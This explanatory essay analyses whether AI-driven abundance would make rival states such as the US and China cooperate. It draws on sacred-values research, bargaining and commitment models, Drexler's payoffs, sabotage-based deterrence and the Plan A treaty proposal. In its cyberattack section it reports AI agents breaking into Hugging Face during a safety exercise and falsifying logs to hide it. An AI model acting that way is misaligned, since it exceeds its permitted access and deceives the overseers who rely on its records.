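| 719 Palestinian students | Palestinians give up sovereignty over East Jerusalem | Israel pays each Palestinian family $1,000 a year for 10 years | Israel gives up what it believes is its sacred right to the West Bank |

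Among people who were not absolutists, the material benefit reduced opposition, as an economist would expect. Among absolutists, it increased both anger and support for violent opposition to the deal. In some versions the benefit was a life of peace and prosperity instead of money, and absolutists reacted the same way. This matters for Drexler because he hopes rivals will choose peace and prosperity.

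Symbolic concessions had the opposite effect. They roughly halved the odds of intense anger and disgust among absolutist students, and the odds that absolutist refugees would say they'd feel joy at news of a suicide attack. The concessions also reduced support for violence among settlers and refugees, although Ginges and colleagues do not report such a fall among students. People who heard about these concessions were no more confident that the deal would succeed, so they seem to have responded to the gesture itself.

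The payments were tiny compared with the gains in Drexler's argument. A billion dollars a year came to less than $150 per Israeli. People might well treat a small payment for sacred land as an insult but hesitate to refuse one that would make their grandchildren a thousand times richer. Ginges and colleagues predicted the reverse, that larger incentives would cause more outrage, but they compared a benefit with no benefit and did not test a range of amounts.

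#### Later studies and contrary evidence

Some of the same researchers found a similar effect in Iran. In *Sacred values and conflict over Iran's nuclear program*, Dehghani, Atran and colleagues (2010) surveyed 1,997 Iranians online. About 14% of those asked about nuclear energy said that Iran should not give up its programme however great the benefits. When a deal to give it up came with $40 billion in aid or a threat of new sanctions, this group approved of the deal less and expected more public anger. The researchers found no such effect for nuclear weapons, even though a similar percentage treated those as sacred.

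The Iranian result is weaker than the earlier one. Only 193 participants treated nuclear energy as sacred, and the fall in their approval was barely significant, even on a one-tailed test, which looks for a change in only one direction. The sample was also mostly male and highly educated, and over 40% lived outside Iran. But nuclear energy is a recent issue, so if the result is right, people can come to treat something as sacred within a few decades. An agreement that settled all of today's sacred disputes might therefore face new ones later.

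Scientific American's *The Psychology of the Taboo Trade-Off* reports that Ginges and Atran also found the effect among students at Indonesian Islamic schools, who became less willing to compromise on Islamic law when offered a material incentive. The same few researchers took part in all three studies, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent teams would be.

Other psychologists have argued that many such values are only "pseudosacred", and that people find ways to compromise once the consequences of refusing become serious enough. They based this mainly on experiments in which North American students considered unrealistic scenarios. Ginges and colleagues therefore chose people with a real stake in the conflict, but their deals were also hypothetical, so an absolutist lost nothing by refusing them.

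The prospects for agreement look better when a larger set of possible deals is considered. For *Revealing the zone of possible agreement between parties in conflict*, Cavatorta, Groom and Sher (2025) asked 1,197 Palestinians and 679 Israelis in 2022 to rank hypothetical peace agreements. Each agreement either changed or kept the present position on each of eight issues, including settlements, water, prisoners and holy sites, giving 256 combinations. From the rankings, the researchers estimated that both peoples would, on average, prefer 55 of these to the status quo.

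All 55 agreements included Palestinian recognition of Israel as the nation-state of the Jewish people, which resembles a concession that Ginges and colleagues treated as taboo. The agreement with the largest joint gains added free movement, open access to holy sites and the release of some prisoners, but it let the settlements keep growing and did not create a Palestinian state. Cavatorta and colleagues also cite work in Cyprus, where offers of direct benefits such as money increased both Greek and Turkish Cypriots' support for an agreement.

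These findings can fit with the backfire effect, because an agreement that suits the average person may still enrage a minority. A quarter of the Israelis preferred the status quo to every deal they saw. The method assumes that people can trade one issue against another, which absolutists say they will not do. Israelis who had suffered from the conflict, or knew someone who had, would accept far fewer agreements than other Israelis (23 or 29, as the paper gives both figures, compared with 99). The survey was done before the attack of 7 October 2023 and the war in Gaza, so opinions may have hardened since.

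The experiments also tested a different offer from Drexler's bargain. People reacted badly to being offered money to give up a sacred claim for good. Rivals who postpone a conflict can keep their claims, and they could share the gains from AI without making any payment conditional on surrender. Nobody has tested whether absolutists would find this less offensive. It would avoid putting a price on what they hold sacred, but someone would still control the disputed land in the meantime.

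#### People who fight against the odds

Sacred values might also lead people to fight when they are unlikely to win. Atran (2025), in *What Sustains Wars*, argues that "devoted actors", whose identity has merged with that of their group, will resist for sacred causes against overwhelming odds. He cites Britain, which kept fighting in 1940 although Hitler offered it better terms than he gave France. If he is right, devoted actors do not weigh a share against a gamble as the break-even calculation assumes. But the British also had good reason to doubt Hitler's promises, as Atran acknowledges, so calculation might also have led them to keep fighting.

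Even devoted people may change under the influence of their peers. *Neuroimaging 'will to fight' for sacred values* describes an experiment with about 30 supporters of a group associated with Al Qaeda. After hearing that their peers were less willing to fight and die for particular values, they lowered their own stated willingness about as much for sacred values as for others. They also reported more moral outrage at their peers over the sacred values. The sample is very small, but the result gives some support to waiting, because a change in community opinion over many years might weaken a sacred commitment even if money does not.

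### Can rivals divide a holy place?

The political scientist Ron Hassner argued in 2003 that holy places are indivisible because believers think that dividing one would destroy its value, that its boundaries are fixed, and that no other place can replace it. On this view, economic growth does not help resolve disputes over holy places. Hassner thinks politicians can sometimes make progress with the help of religious leaders, who have the authority to reinterpret what a site requires.

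Stacie Goddard, another political scientist, replied that territory becomes indivisible through politics. Leaders who justify their claims in absolute terms to win support at home may be unable to accept a compromise later. If Goddard is right, a place that looks indivisible today may once have been open to negotiation, and might be again. Leaders who plan to postpone a dispute would also have a reason to avoid absolute terms in the meantime.

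Two cases show how mixed the record is:

- **Hebron.** Jews and Muslims both revere the Tomb of the Patriarchs. After an Israeli settler killed 29 Muslim worshippers there in 1994, Israel divided the building into Jewish and Muslim sections, and each community has the whole of it on about ten days a year. Both still worship there, but under military guard and with lasting resentment.
- **Ayodhya.** A Hindu crowd demolished a sixteenth-century mosque in this Indian city in 1992. In 2010 a court ordered a three-way division of the site, and both Hindu and Muslim groups appealed. In 2019 the Supreme Court gave the whole site to the Hindus and ordered the government to provide land elsewhere for a mosque.

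Rivals can sometimes separate the right to worship at a site from sovereignty over it. In the survey by Cavatorta and colleagues, Palestinians valued unrestricted access to holy sites, and Israelis on average did not see that access as a loss. Many pilgrims can use the same courtyard, at different hours if necessary, but it is much harder for two states to share the final say over who polices it.

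In theory, the rivals could also toss a coin for the whole site, as Ord suggests for choices that are hard to divide, and avoid the destruction of a war with the same odds. But believers who are outraged by an offer of money would probably be outraged by this too, and it would work only if the loser accepted the result.

### Sacred soil in Drexler's payoffs

In *Coercive Cooperation*, Drexler gives two great powers a payoff of 95 each if they cooperate. If one dominates the other, the winner gets 100 and the loser gets −100. With these payoffs, a state would need a chance of success above 97.5% to prefer trying to dominate. Drexler concedes in a footnote that the small difference between 95 and 100 is based on material welfare and "may undervalue the joys of crushing an adversary, reclaiming sacred national soil, etc."

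The omission would have to be very large to change the result by itself. If regaining the land added 50 to the value of winning, the break-even probability would still be 0.78. Two evenly matched states would both want to fight only if it added more than 190.

The result is much less secure if cooperation means giving up the land for good. If that loss lowers the value of cooperating by 50, and regaining the land still adds 50 to the value of winning, the break-even probability falls to 0.58. If the state's leaders also think an honourable defeat is better than surrender, and rate defeat at 0 instead of −100, it falls to 0.3.

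An agreement that leaves the claim to the land unresolved avoids part of this loss, which is another reason to postpone such disputes. Drexler adds that each side can still enjoy thwarting its adversary's supposed plans for world domination. A government might therefore present peace to its voters as a victory, but it could not say that it had recovered the land.

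## Why rivals may race although both would gain from a deal

Two governments could agree on how to divide the gains from AI, have no sacred claims against each other, and still end up in an arms race. Each might doubt that the other would keep the agreement after growing stronger, or fear that the other would strike first. Abundance does not remove these fears, and it would help pay for the weapons that cause them.

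### Why states fight when they could bargain

In 1995 the political scientist James Fearon asked why states ever fight, when war destroys things that both sides want. Suppose two states dispute something worth 100. State A has a 60% chance of winning a war, and fighting would cost each side 10. A can expect 50 from a war and B can expect 30, so both would do better with any division that gives A between 50 and 70. Conflicting aims alone therefore cannot explain a war. Something must also stop the states from finding one of these divisions or keeping to it.

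Secrecy can stop rivals from finding a deal that both would accept. Each state knows things about its own strength that its rival does not, and each has a reason to exaggerate that strength. Suppose the prize is worth 100 and each state would lose 10 by racing for it. If A believes it has a 75% chance of winning and B believes it has a 60% chance, A will demand at least 65 and B at least 50, which adds up to more than 100. Secrets about AI may be especially hard to share. A government could prove that it had a powerful new cyberweapon by demonstrating it, but its rival might then learn how to block the weapon.

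This complicates Drexler's argument that no one can be justifiably confident of winning an AI race. If both governments accept that, they have good reason not to race. But a government that has made a secret breakthrough may think it can be confident of winning, and its rival may have made a breakthrough too. In *Coercive Cooperation*, Drexler claims only that uncertainty is "sometimes stabilizing".

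A larger prize makes such mistakes less dangerous if war would destroy it. If each side lost 40 by fighting instead of 10, A would demand only 35 and B only 20, which leaves plenty of room for a deal even though both are too optimistic.

### Promises that a stronger rival may break

Even if both sides know exactly how strong they are, a deal can fail because one of them cannot be trusted to keep it later. Political scientists call this a commitment problem. Robert Powell argued in 2006 that its various forms all result from a large and rapid shift in power.

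Suppose A and B are rivals for a prize worth 100, of which 10 will arrive this decade and 90 afterwards. A has a 70% chance of winning a war today, but B is catching up, and by the end of the decade A's chance will be only 30%. In a war, each side loses the equivalent of a tenth of whatever is still at stake. If A fights now, it can expect 70 − 10 = 60. If it waits, B could let it have all 10 that arrive this decade. But B would later need to offer only what A could get by fighting then, which is 27 − 9 = 18. A can count on only 10 + 18 = 28 by waiting, so it attacks now.

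B also loses from this. It can expect only 20 from a war today, and it would promise A 65% of everything permanently. But once B was stronger, it could expect 54 of the remaining 90 by fighting, compared with 31.5 by keeping its promise. A expects this, so it does not believe the promise. If A's chance of winning were going to fall only to 68%, B could compensate A for the loss out of this decade's wealth, and the two could stay at peace.

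AI could shift power much faster than ordinary growth does. In *Introducing Plan A*, an essay on a proposed agreement between the United States and China, Scott Alexander imagines the American economy growing by 150% a year and the Chinese economy by 100%. The American economy would double relative to China's about every three years, compared with 24 years for the rising power discussed earlier. If the two economies started equal, America's would be nine times as large after ten years. A government that expected to fall behind this quickly would know that its rival could later force changes to any division they had agreed on. It might speed up its own AI projects, sabotage its rival's, or even go to war.

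Abundance also does less to restrain a party that doubts its rival's promise to share. In the two-party model, a party offered half of a thousandfold expansion needs a 92% chance of success to prefer seizing control, if failure would destroy the expansion. If the party sees only a 50% chance that its rival will honour the division, and expects to be no better off than today if the rival breaks it, the required chance of success falls to 46%. If a rival who broke the deal would still leave the party a tenth of the total, the required chance is 81%. Leaders therefore have to judge how a dominant rival would treat them, as well as how likely the rival is to become dominant.

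Powell also applied the idea to prizes that nobody can divide, such as a disputed shrine. Rivals may fight over such a prize instead of tossing a coin for it because neither trusts the other to accept losing.

### Drexler's payoffs

Drexler describes the choice between two great powers with four outcomes. In each cell, A's payoff comes first.

| | B cooperates | B seeks domination |
|---|---|---|
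| **A cooperates** | 95, 95 | −100, 100 |
| **A seeks domination** | 100, −100 | ±100? for each |

His question mark stands for the deep uncertainty of a race in which both sides seek domination. If ±100 means an even chance of winning or losing everything, its average is 0. The table then becomes a *prisoner's dilemma*, a game in which each side does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does. If B seeks domination, A averages 0 by doing the same and gets −100 by cooperating. If B cooperates, A gets 100 by seeking domination and 95 by cooperating. Both therefore seek domination and average 0, although each would get 95 if both cooperated.

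On this reading, Drexler is wrong to think that rational, well-informed states with confidence in each other would cooperate, because a state certain of its rival's cooperation would still gain 5 by betraying it. People who play the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly can deter betrayal by punishing it in the next round, but a state that had lost to a dominant rival might never get a next round.

He is right if an attempt to dominate a cooperative rival might fail. If failure costs the attacker 100, an attempt that succeeds with probability p is worth 200p − 100, which is less than cooperation is worth unless p is above the 97.5% mentioned earlier. Each side now prefers to cooperate if the other cooperates, but still prefers to seek domination if the other seeks it. Game theorists call this an *assurance game*, and the outcome depends on trust.

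Cooperation can require a lot of trust. Suppose an attempt to dominate a cooperative rival has an 80% chance of success and is therefore worth 60, and a cooperator that is attacked always gets −100. If q is a party's confidence that its rival will cooperate, cooperating is worth 95q − 100(1 − q) and seeking domination is worth 60q. The party should cooperate only if it is at least 74% confident that its rival will too.

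A cooperator might be unharmed when an attack fails, so the table also shows how confident a cooperator must be if it ends up with 0 in that case.

| Chance that an attempt against a cooperator succeeds | Confidence needed if the victim always gets −100 | Confidence needed if the victim gets 0 when the attempt fails |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 36% | 5% |
| 50% | 51% | 34% |
| 80% | 74% | 70% |
| 90% | 87% | 86% |
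| 97.5% | 100% | 100% |

A party that can reliably fend off attacks without being harmed needs very little trust in its rival. A defence that defeats the attacker but doesn't save the defender's cities is much less reassuring, because the defender would still need 36% confidence in its rival even if an attack would almost certainly fail.

Cooperation is worth 95 only because of abundance. If it were worth 50, a party with an 80% chance of dominating a cooperative rival would try to do so however much it trusted that rival. Abundance can therefore make trust sufficient for cooperation where it otherwise would not be, but it does not create that trust. Fear of the race itself also makes cooperation easier. If a mutual bid for domination were worth an average of −50 instead of 0, because it might ruin both sides, a party with the same 80% chance would need to be only 59% confident that its rival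 would cooperate, down from 74%.

Drexler puts more of the blame on a lack of imagination. He thinks leaders dismiss cooperation because they cannot picture defences that would make it safe, and no state will accept subordination, so a race looks like the only realistic option. He also mentions military and political institutions built around winning, and the fear that a rival would exploit any move towards cooperation. Better analysis could help leaders see how cooperation might be made safe. But a leader who fully understood Drexler's analysis, and was 60% confident that a rival would cooperate, would still have reason to race if racing had an 80% chance of success.

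### Defences that threaten no one

Drexler's main remedy is *defensive stability*, in which each side can protect itself without being able to threaten the others. It draws on Robert Jervis's 1978 analysis of the *security dilemma*, in which a state's efforts to make itself safer leave its rivals less safe. Jervis thought the problem depended on whether attack or defence has the advantage, and on whether states can tell offensive weapons from defensive ones. If attack has the advantage and the weapons look alike, a frightened state arms itself as an aggressor would. A peaceful state can avoid this when defence has the advantage and the weapons look different, because it can build fortifications that its neighbours recognise as purely defensive.

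Drexler claims that AI could move the world from the most dangerous of these conditions to the safest. Factories run by advanced AI would quickly produce many weapons designed to be usable only for defense, and inspectors would confirm the design. Drexler also expects AI to write software along with mathematical proofs that it works as specified, which could make computers much harder to break into.

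Strong defences would also answer an earlier question about unequal shares. Suppose an attacker has to spend k times as much as a defender to win. A party with a share s of all resources can then hold off a rival that owns the rest if

s > 1/(k + 1)

If attack and defence cost the same, each side needs half of the total resources to be safe. If an attacker must spend three times as much as the defender, a quarter is enough, and if it must spend ten times as much, about 9% is enough. These shares don't depend on the size of the total, so growth alone does not make a small share any safer. Drexler's argument therefore requires technology that raises k, the ratio of what an attacker must spend to what the defender spends.

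Drexler says little about what that technology would be. He argues that superintelligent AI in the right position could "thwart anything", and gives the example of systems monitoring gene synthesis everywhere to stop anyone from making a pandemic virus. But an attacker would also have advanced AI, and would choose the moment and the target. Drexler also admits that such powerful monitoring sounds dystopian, and leaves the question of who would control it to a wider debate about governance.

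Some defences also make attack easier. A missile shield protects cities, but it lets its owner attack without fearing retaliation, which is one reason the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their shields in 1972. Even if both sides would be safer once both had shields, the first to finish would have a dangerous advantage until the other caught up, so the two would have to build them at the same pace.

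Drexler hopes to win over the arms industry by redirecting the race instead of stopping it. Companies and laboratories that build offensive weapons would use the same skills and factories to build defences, so their investments would not be wasted. But factories that can easily switch to making defences can easily switch back. Inspectors would then have to watch what the factories could make next month as well as what the armies have now, which weakens the distinction between offence and defence on which Jervis's safest condition depends.

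### Inspecting a rival without learning its secrets

Even good defences reassure a rival only if it can check what they are, but an inspector who could see every detail of a country's air defences could also find the gaps. In 2020 the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argued that arms control is rare partly because inspections thorough enough to catch cheating may also reveal enough to help an attacker.

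Drexler proposes *structured transparency*, which would let each side learn only certain facts about the other. The tools he lists in *Framework for a Hypercapable World* include automatic redaction, limits on which questions an inspector can ask and how often, set periods of access, and permissions that require several parties to agree. An AI system might search a rival's shipping records for signs of a missile programme and report only whether it found any.

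Both sides would have to trust that system. If one government built it, the other might suspect a hidden channel for spying, and if both built it, each would need experts able to check the other's work. Drexler suggests building confidence in small steps, which makes sense when an early mistake would do little harm. This approach protects less well if a rival can gain a decisive lead while the inspectors are still working on minor matters.

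He concedes that peace does not strictly require verification, since nuclear deterrence has prevented a major war without resolving the rivals' suspicions. But he considers deterrence fragile because it could fail catastrophically.

### Pressure towards mutual gain

Drexler's third idea, which gives his article its name, applies when only one side understands that both could be secure. That side could pressure the other into accepting a deal that benefits both. Drexler borrows a distinction from the economist Thomas Schelling. A *threat* is a promise of punishment that would also hurt whoever carried it out, so the other side may not believe it. A *warning* is a description of what will happen anyway. For example, a government could warn its rival, "If we both keep racing, either of us might be destroyed."

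Some of the other government's own analysts will already see the danger and may add to the pressure from inside. Drexler advises against a confrontational approach because it would make it harder for them to speak up. He adds that if a rival understood that mutual security was possible and still refused it, this would suggest hostile intent and justify stronger military preparations.

That inference could be dangerous. A rival might refuse because it doubts the technology, distrusts the inspectors or thinks the proposed terms would keep it in second place. The military preparations would then confirm its fears. Drexler observes in the same article that, under deep uncertainty, building up forces to deter an attack looks the same in practice as seeking superiority. Building up forces to press for a fair deal also looks the same, unless the side doing so accepts visible limits on itself.

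An article in War on the Rocks, an online defence magazine, argued that arms races have historically been less dangerous than people assume. Drexler replies that this may be true of gradual and predictable competition, but that competition in AI is neither gradual nor predictable.

### Why AI might favour attack

Jervis's framework could also support a much gloomier forecast. If AI gave a large advantage to whoever moved first, there might be no division that both sides preferred to war. Suppose that in a dispute worth 100, whichever side struck first would have a 70% chance of winning, and each side would lose 10 by fighting, whoever won. Each could expect 60 by striking first, so each would demand at least 60, and no division of 100 could satisfy both. A deal becomes possible only if each side would lose more than 20 by fighting.

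Several developments could create such an advantage:

- **A runaway lead.** If AI speeds up its own development, a rival that is six months behind may never catch up. It would have to act before the leader pulled away, and the leader would know this.
- **Cyberattack.** An attacker can copy a working intrusion thousands of times, while hospitals and power companies take years to replace old software. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports that nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise and tried to hide it by falsifying logs.
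- **Finding hidden weapons.** Nuclear deterrence depends on submarines and mobile missiles surviving a first strike. If AI could track them from sensor data, a state might fear losing its deterrent overnight. Edward Geist and Andrew Lohn of RAND warned in 2018 that the mere belief that a rival could do this might be destabilising.
- **Speed.** In VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council warns that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on machine recommendations. ("SI", for "super intelligence", is the Trump administration's term for AI.) He also says that China's army wants AI in order to act faster than its adversaries.

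The Hugging Face incident shows that AI agents can break into real systems without their developers intending it. But attackers may not keep the advantage, because software companies can use similar models to find and repair weaknesses first. Submarines may also be able to hide from better sensors. A leader's decision depends most on whether moving first would be decisive, and nobody knows this about any of the four.

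A cyberattack could cripple a rival's AI projects for a year while leaving the attacker's own factories running. Like the quiet coup discussed earlier, such an attack might not put the gains from advanced AI at risk, so the prospect of abundance would do little to discourage it.

### Deterrence by sabotage

Some strategists accept that rivals will not trust each other and want to use the threat of attack to keep the peace. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, describes "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which no state tries to gain dominance through AI because each expects its rivals to sabotage the project. Rivals could begin with covert cyberattacks on training runs and eventually bomb data centres. Hendrycks and his co-authors think great powers are already in this position, and they recommend making it more stable, for instance by building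 large data centres far from cities.

In the payoff table, sabotage would lower the chance that a bid for domination succeeds. It is attractive largely because it does not require trust. If the chance of success fell from 80% to 50%, the confidence each side needed would fall from 74% to 51%.

For a deal to work, rivals must notice a dangerous project in time. Satellites can count missile silos, but a better algorithm might make an ordinary data centre dangerous without any visible change. Each side would have a reason to hide its best work, and to strike early before it lost track of the other's project. The two sides would also need to agree on which projects were dangerous. A government might see its new model as a commercial product that would help its doctors, while its rival saw a bid for supremacy.

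Sabotage could also delay the wealth that both sides want. Deterrence would at best stop either side from taking everything. It would not help them agree on shares or reassure the weaker side that the leader would not slowly outgrow it.

### Plan A

In July 2026, the AI Futures Project, a research group headed by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, proposed a joint US–Chinese regime. Its announcement, *AI 2040*, presents the scenario, called "Plan A", as a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, the two governments act in time to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* describes the plan as basically an arms control deal that lets each country take time over safety without worrying that the other will race ahead.

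Alexander, who wrote some of the text, explains how the deal would work between governments that expect each other to cheat:

1. The two countries jointly control the supply of new AI chips, which only a few companies can design or manufacture.
2. They trace existing chips through customer records and by looking for large data centres. The AI Futures Project estimates that they could find 98.5% of them.
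3. They move the chips to licensed data centres, where each side's inspectors install equipment that monitors what the other is doing. Developing this equipment would take a year or two.
4. Both countries raise the permitted level of AI capability at the same time and by the same amount.

Each country would still regulate its own companies. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, the first monitoring hardware would cost less than $10 billion and might add 0.1–1% to the price of each new data centre. This is far less than an arms race would cost, so money is unlikely to be the main obstacle.

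The fourth step addresses the problem Powell described. If both sides advance together, neither has to fear that the other will soon be strong enough to break the agreement. The plan is meant to prevent the danger in Alexander's example, where the American economy grows to nine times the size of China's. The two countries would confine the fastest AI-driven growth to special zones that both could monitor.

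The plan also includes a form of deterrence. If the deal collapsed, each side could use kill switches to destroy the chips the other had added under it. Or the two sides could build new data centres in third countries, with American ones in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada, where a rival could destroy them without bloodshed and with less risk of a world war. Sabotage would be safer than under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, because both sides would know in advance what the other could destroy. But whoever controlled the switches could also use them in a surprise attack, unless each side was equally exposed.

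#### Hidden chips and a shrinking deadline

A government could still train a dangerous AI on the 1.5% of chips that inspectors missed. The AI Futures Project calculates that gaining a decisive advantage this way would take more than a decade. But the deal would stop working, as Alexander acknowledges, if better algorithms let a small hidden cluster do what now takes a data centre the size of a city. The plan is therefore to get what is needed from the agreement within a decade or two.

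Treaties between rivals often last no longer than that. Alexander points out that Russia suspended New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons, in 2023, and that the treaty expired in 2026. A longer agreement could give researchers more time to make AI safe, but the parties would be more likely to fall out before it ended.

The scenario gets round this by having AI systems enforce the deal. Both countries pause AI development once their systems are about as able as the best human experts, and use those systems to work on safety. Around 2040, once everyone is very confident that the systems are trustworthy, governments give them control of nuclear weapons and other means of breaking the peace. People would still decide ordinary policy, but an AI would refuse an order to launch a pointless war. If this worked, it would solve the commitment problem, since no later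 leader could break the promise. It would also be very hard to undo, so both sides would have to be sure that neither had built a secret loyalty into the systems, and that they would not regret the terms.

#### Why the leader might refuse

Alexander thinks China would plausibly agree, because it shares many American worries about the speed of change and is losing the race, so an enforced tie would be an improvement. America's lead makes its own agreement harder to explain. The plan depends on an unusually wise American president who concludes that the race has become uncontrollable. A president who thought the United States was likely to win safely would see the deal as giving up that lead for nothing.

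In the plan, abundance seems to matter more for winning over voters and smaller countries than for persuading the two rivals. Alexander writes that powerful AI would create a surplus "that can satisfy everyone". In the scenario, Americans receive a yearly dividend that rises from $25,000 in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035, and other countries accept the rules in exchange for access to AI and a share of the wealth. Kokotajlo told Semafor that people who want to benefit from "growth and abundance" must avoid the risks. But Alexander attributes China's agreement to fear of losing control and fear of losing the race.

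### What the US–China talks have produced

American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI, and the two governments discussed it again during trade negotiations in September 2026. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that this was the first AI dialogue under their trade consultation mechanism. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, proposed a system for the two governments to alert each other to AI incidents. The talks did not cover American controls on chip exports, according to Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026).

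Later that week President Xi Jinping visited the White House. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), from ChinaTechNews.com, quotes nearly identical announcements from the two governments. The governments established a dialogue on the "risks and benefits" of AI and agreed to set up a channel for reporting incidents.

Two months later, the channel still had no public rules. After the leaders' meeting on 19 November, The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reported that the two sides had agreed in principle to explore a way of notifying each other, but that its scope and operation remained unclear. In VOA's report on the channel, the China analyst Paul Triolo says the channel would require each government first to make its own AI companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on which incidents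 to pass on.

The November meeting also produced an understanding on military AI. Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). VOA notes that no written statement from the talks included this agreement. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. Checking would be difficult because an outsider who saw an attack could not easily tell whether an officer had considered it or simply followed a machine's advice.

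The governments scheduled the next round of the dialogue for 27 November, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. Bessent expected the two sides to compare methods of testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), which cited a speech on 10 November.

These steps could prevent a war that neither side wants. If an American company's AI agents accidentally attacked a Chinese hospital, a quick message might stop Beijing from treating the attack as an act of war. The talks may also help each side learn how the other thinks about AI, and so raise their confidence a little. But an incident channel does not limit what either government can build or let either inspect the other's data centres, so it does little to ease the fear that a stronger rival will break its promises.

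The contest over chips has meanwhile become harsher. On 16 November, three days before the leaders met, the United States announced new measures to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips in overseas data centres. Beijing threatened countermeasures the next day. Washington sees these restrictions as protecting its security, but they also slow China's progress relative to America's, and such a shift makes a weaker rival doubt any later agreement. The restrictions may also push China to make its own chips. Bessent said that Chinese buyers had placed few orders for the best American chip they can get under licence because China was trying to build its own industry. If China did make more of its own chips, a joint regime like Plan A would depend even more on inspectors getting into Chinese factories.

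Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, told a panel that the September results may already be close to the most the relationship allows. He said the United States is ahead, but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. That makes cooperation harder in the assurance game, since both sides can see a chance of winning.

#### Do the two governments appeal to shared abundance?

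The American and Chinese governments both talk about shared benefits from AI. At the November summit of Pacific-rim leaders in Shenzhen, President Trump said AI was bringing "extraordinary prosperity and growth for people all around the globe", according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). Xi had said in July that AI should be a "symphony of international cooperation", and warned that unequal access could create "new historical injustices". In September he told Trump that the two countries had even more reasons to cooperate in AI than to compete, according to Guangming Online's *Xi says China, U.S. have more reasons to cooperate than compete* (2026).

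Neither Trump nor Xi drew Drexler's conclusion that the gains from AI will be large enough to make supremacy less worth pursuing. Trump used the promise of prosperity to argue against restraint. In the same speech he called the United States the world leader in AI and rejected "any form of globalist regulation". Xi's appeal to fairness comes closer to an argument for sharing, but it also suits a country that is behind and wants support from poorer states and access to its rival's technology.

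Bessent spoke of "shared prosperity" too, in the November speech that Shi and Liu (2026) covered for the Chinese state news agency Xinhua in *U.S. officials, experts urge continued efforts toward steady, constructive relations with China*. He meant the two economies in general, and he described the AI dialogue as a way to guard against shared risks and misunderstandings. Ten days later he said American laboratories needed to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models.

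## What past windfalls and economic growth did to conflict

No society has become a thousand times richer within a few decades, so nobody can test Drexler's argument directly. But many places have had smaller windfalls, and some countries have grown more than tenfold over several generations. These cases give some idea of whether larger gains make rivals more peaceful.

### Why a windfall could reduce or increase violence

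Higher wages make fighting more costly, because anyone who joins an armed group gives up a better-paid job. Economists call this the *opportunity-cost effect*. A windfall also makes seizing wealth more attractive because there is more to take, which they call the *rapacity effect*.

Suppose a labourer earns $100 a month picking coffee, and an armed group that extorts money from an oil field offers him $90. If the price of coffee rises and his wage goes up to $150, he has less reason to join. If instead the price of oil doubles and the group can offer $180, he has more reason to join. If his wage and the group's offer both double, he would still earn 10% less by fighting, so general abundance would not change his decision.

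The economists Ernesto Dal Bó and Pedro Dal Bó used this reasoning to predict that violence should fall when the price rises for a good that takes many workers to produce, because much of the extra income goes to wages. Violence should increase when the price rises for a good that takes few workers to produce, because the extra income goes mostly to owners and governments, and armed groups can try to take it from them.

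### Coffee and oil in Colombia

Colombia exports coffee and oil, and its government, left-wing guerrillas and right-wing paramilitaries were fighting a civil war when the prices of these goods changed sharply. *Commodity Price Shocks and Civil Conflict* (Dube and Vargas, 2009) uses records of attacks, clashes and deaths in over 900 municipalities between 1988 and 2005. It compares how violence changed in places that produced a lot of coffee or oil with how it changed elsewhere. World prices drove the changes in income, so local fighting is unlikely to have caused those changes.

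The price of coffee fell by 68% between 1997 and 2003. Dube and Vargas (2013) estimated that the drop led to 18% more guerrilla attacks, 31% more paramilitary attacks and 14% more deaths in the average coffee-growing municipality, relative to places without coffee. Wages and working hours also fell more where people grew more coffee.

Oil had the opposite effect. Its price rose by 137% between 1998 and 2005, and paramilitary attacks increased by an extra 14% in the average oil-producing municipality. Armed groups took the money in several ways. They drilled so many holes in the main pipeline that Colombians called it "the flute", and in one case the mayors of six oil towns gave a paramilitary group control of over half their budgets.

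Other exports followed the same pattern. Higher prices for sugar, bananas, palm oil and tobacco were associated with less violence, and higher prices for coal and gold with more. Satellite images showed no sign that coffee farmers had switched to growing coca, the raw material for cocaine, a switch that might have attracted armed groups.

The direction of these effects is more certain than their size. In their 2009 draft, Dube and Vargas estimated that the fall in coffee prices increased the various kinds of violence by only 4–8%. In the published version, they use each municipality's rainfall and temperature to predict how much coffee it grows, which may explain some of the difference between the two versions' estimates.

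### Do larger prizes start new wars?

Colombia was already at war, so its experience cannot show whether windfalls start wars. In *Economic Shocks and Conflict*, Bazzi and Blattman (2014) studied this question using the export prices of developing countries. Price changes had no effect on new conflicts, even when the changes were large and the countries were already at high risk. Rising prices were weakly linked to shorter and less deadly wars. They concluded that higher revenues help governments fight rebels and give people less reason to join existing conflicts, and that the evidence contradicts the idea of the state as a prize worth capturing. In a 2011 draft, they also warned that errors and a preference for publishing positive results had probably distorted earlier research.

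Bazzi and Blattman's result for farm prices may depend on their price index, which gives a weight to each crop a country exports. They updated the weights as exports changed, but exports can change because a war is coming. In a country that exports coffee and cotton, for example, fighters may drive farmers off their coffee fields. Coffee then gets a smaller weight, and the index changes even if world prices stay the same.

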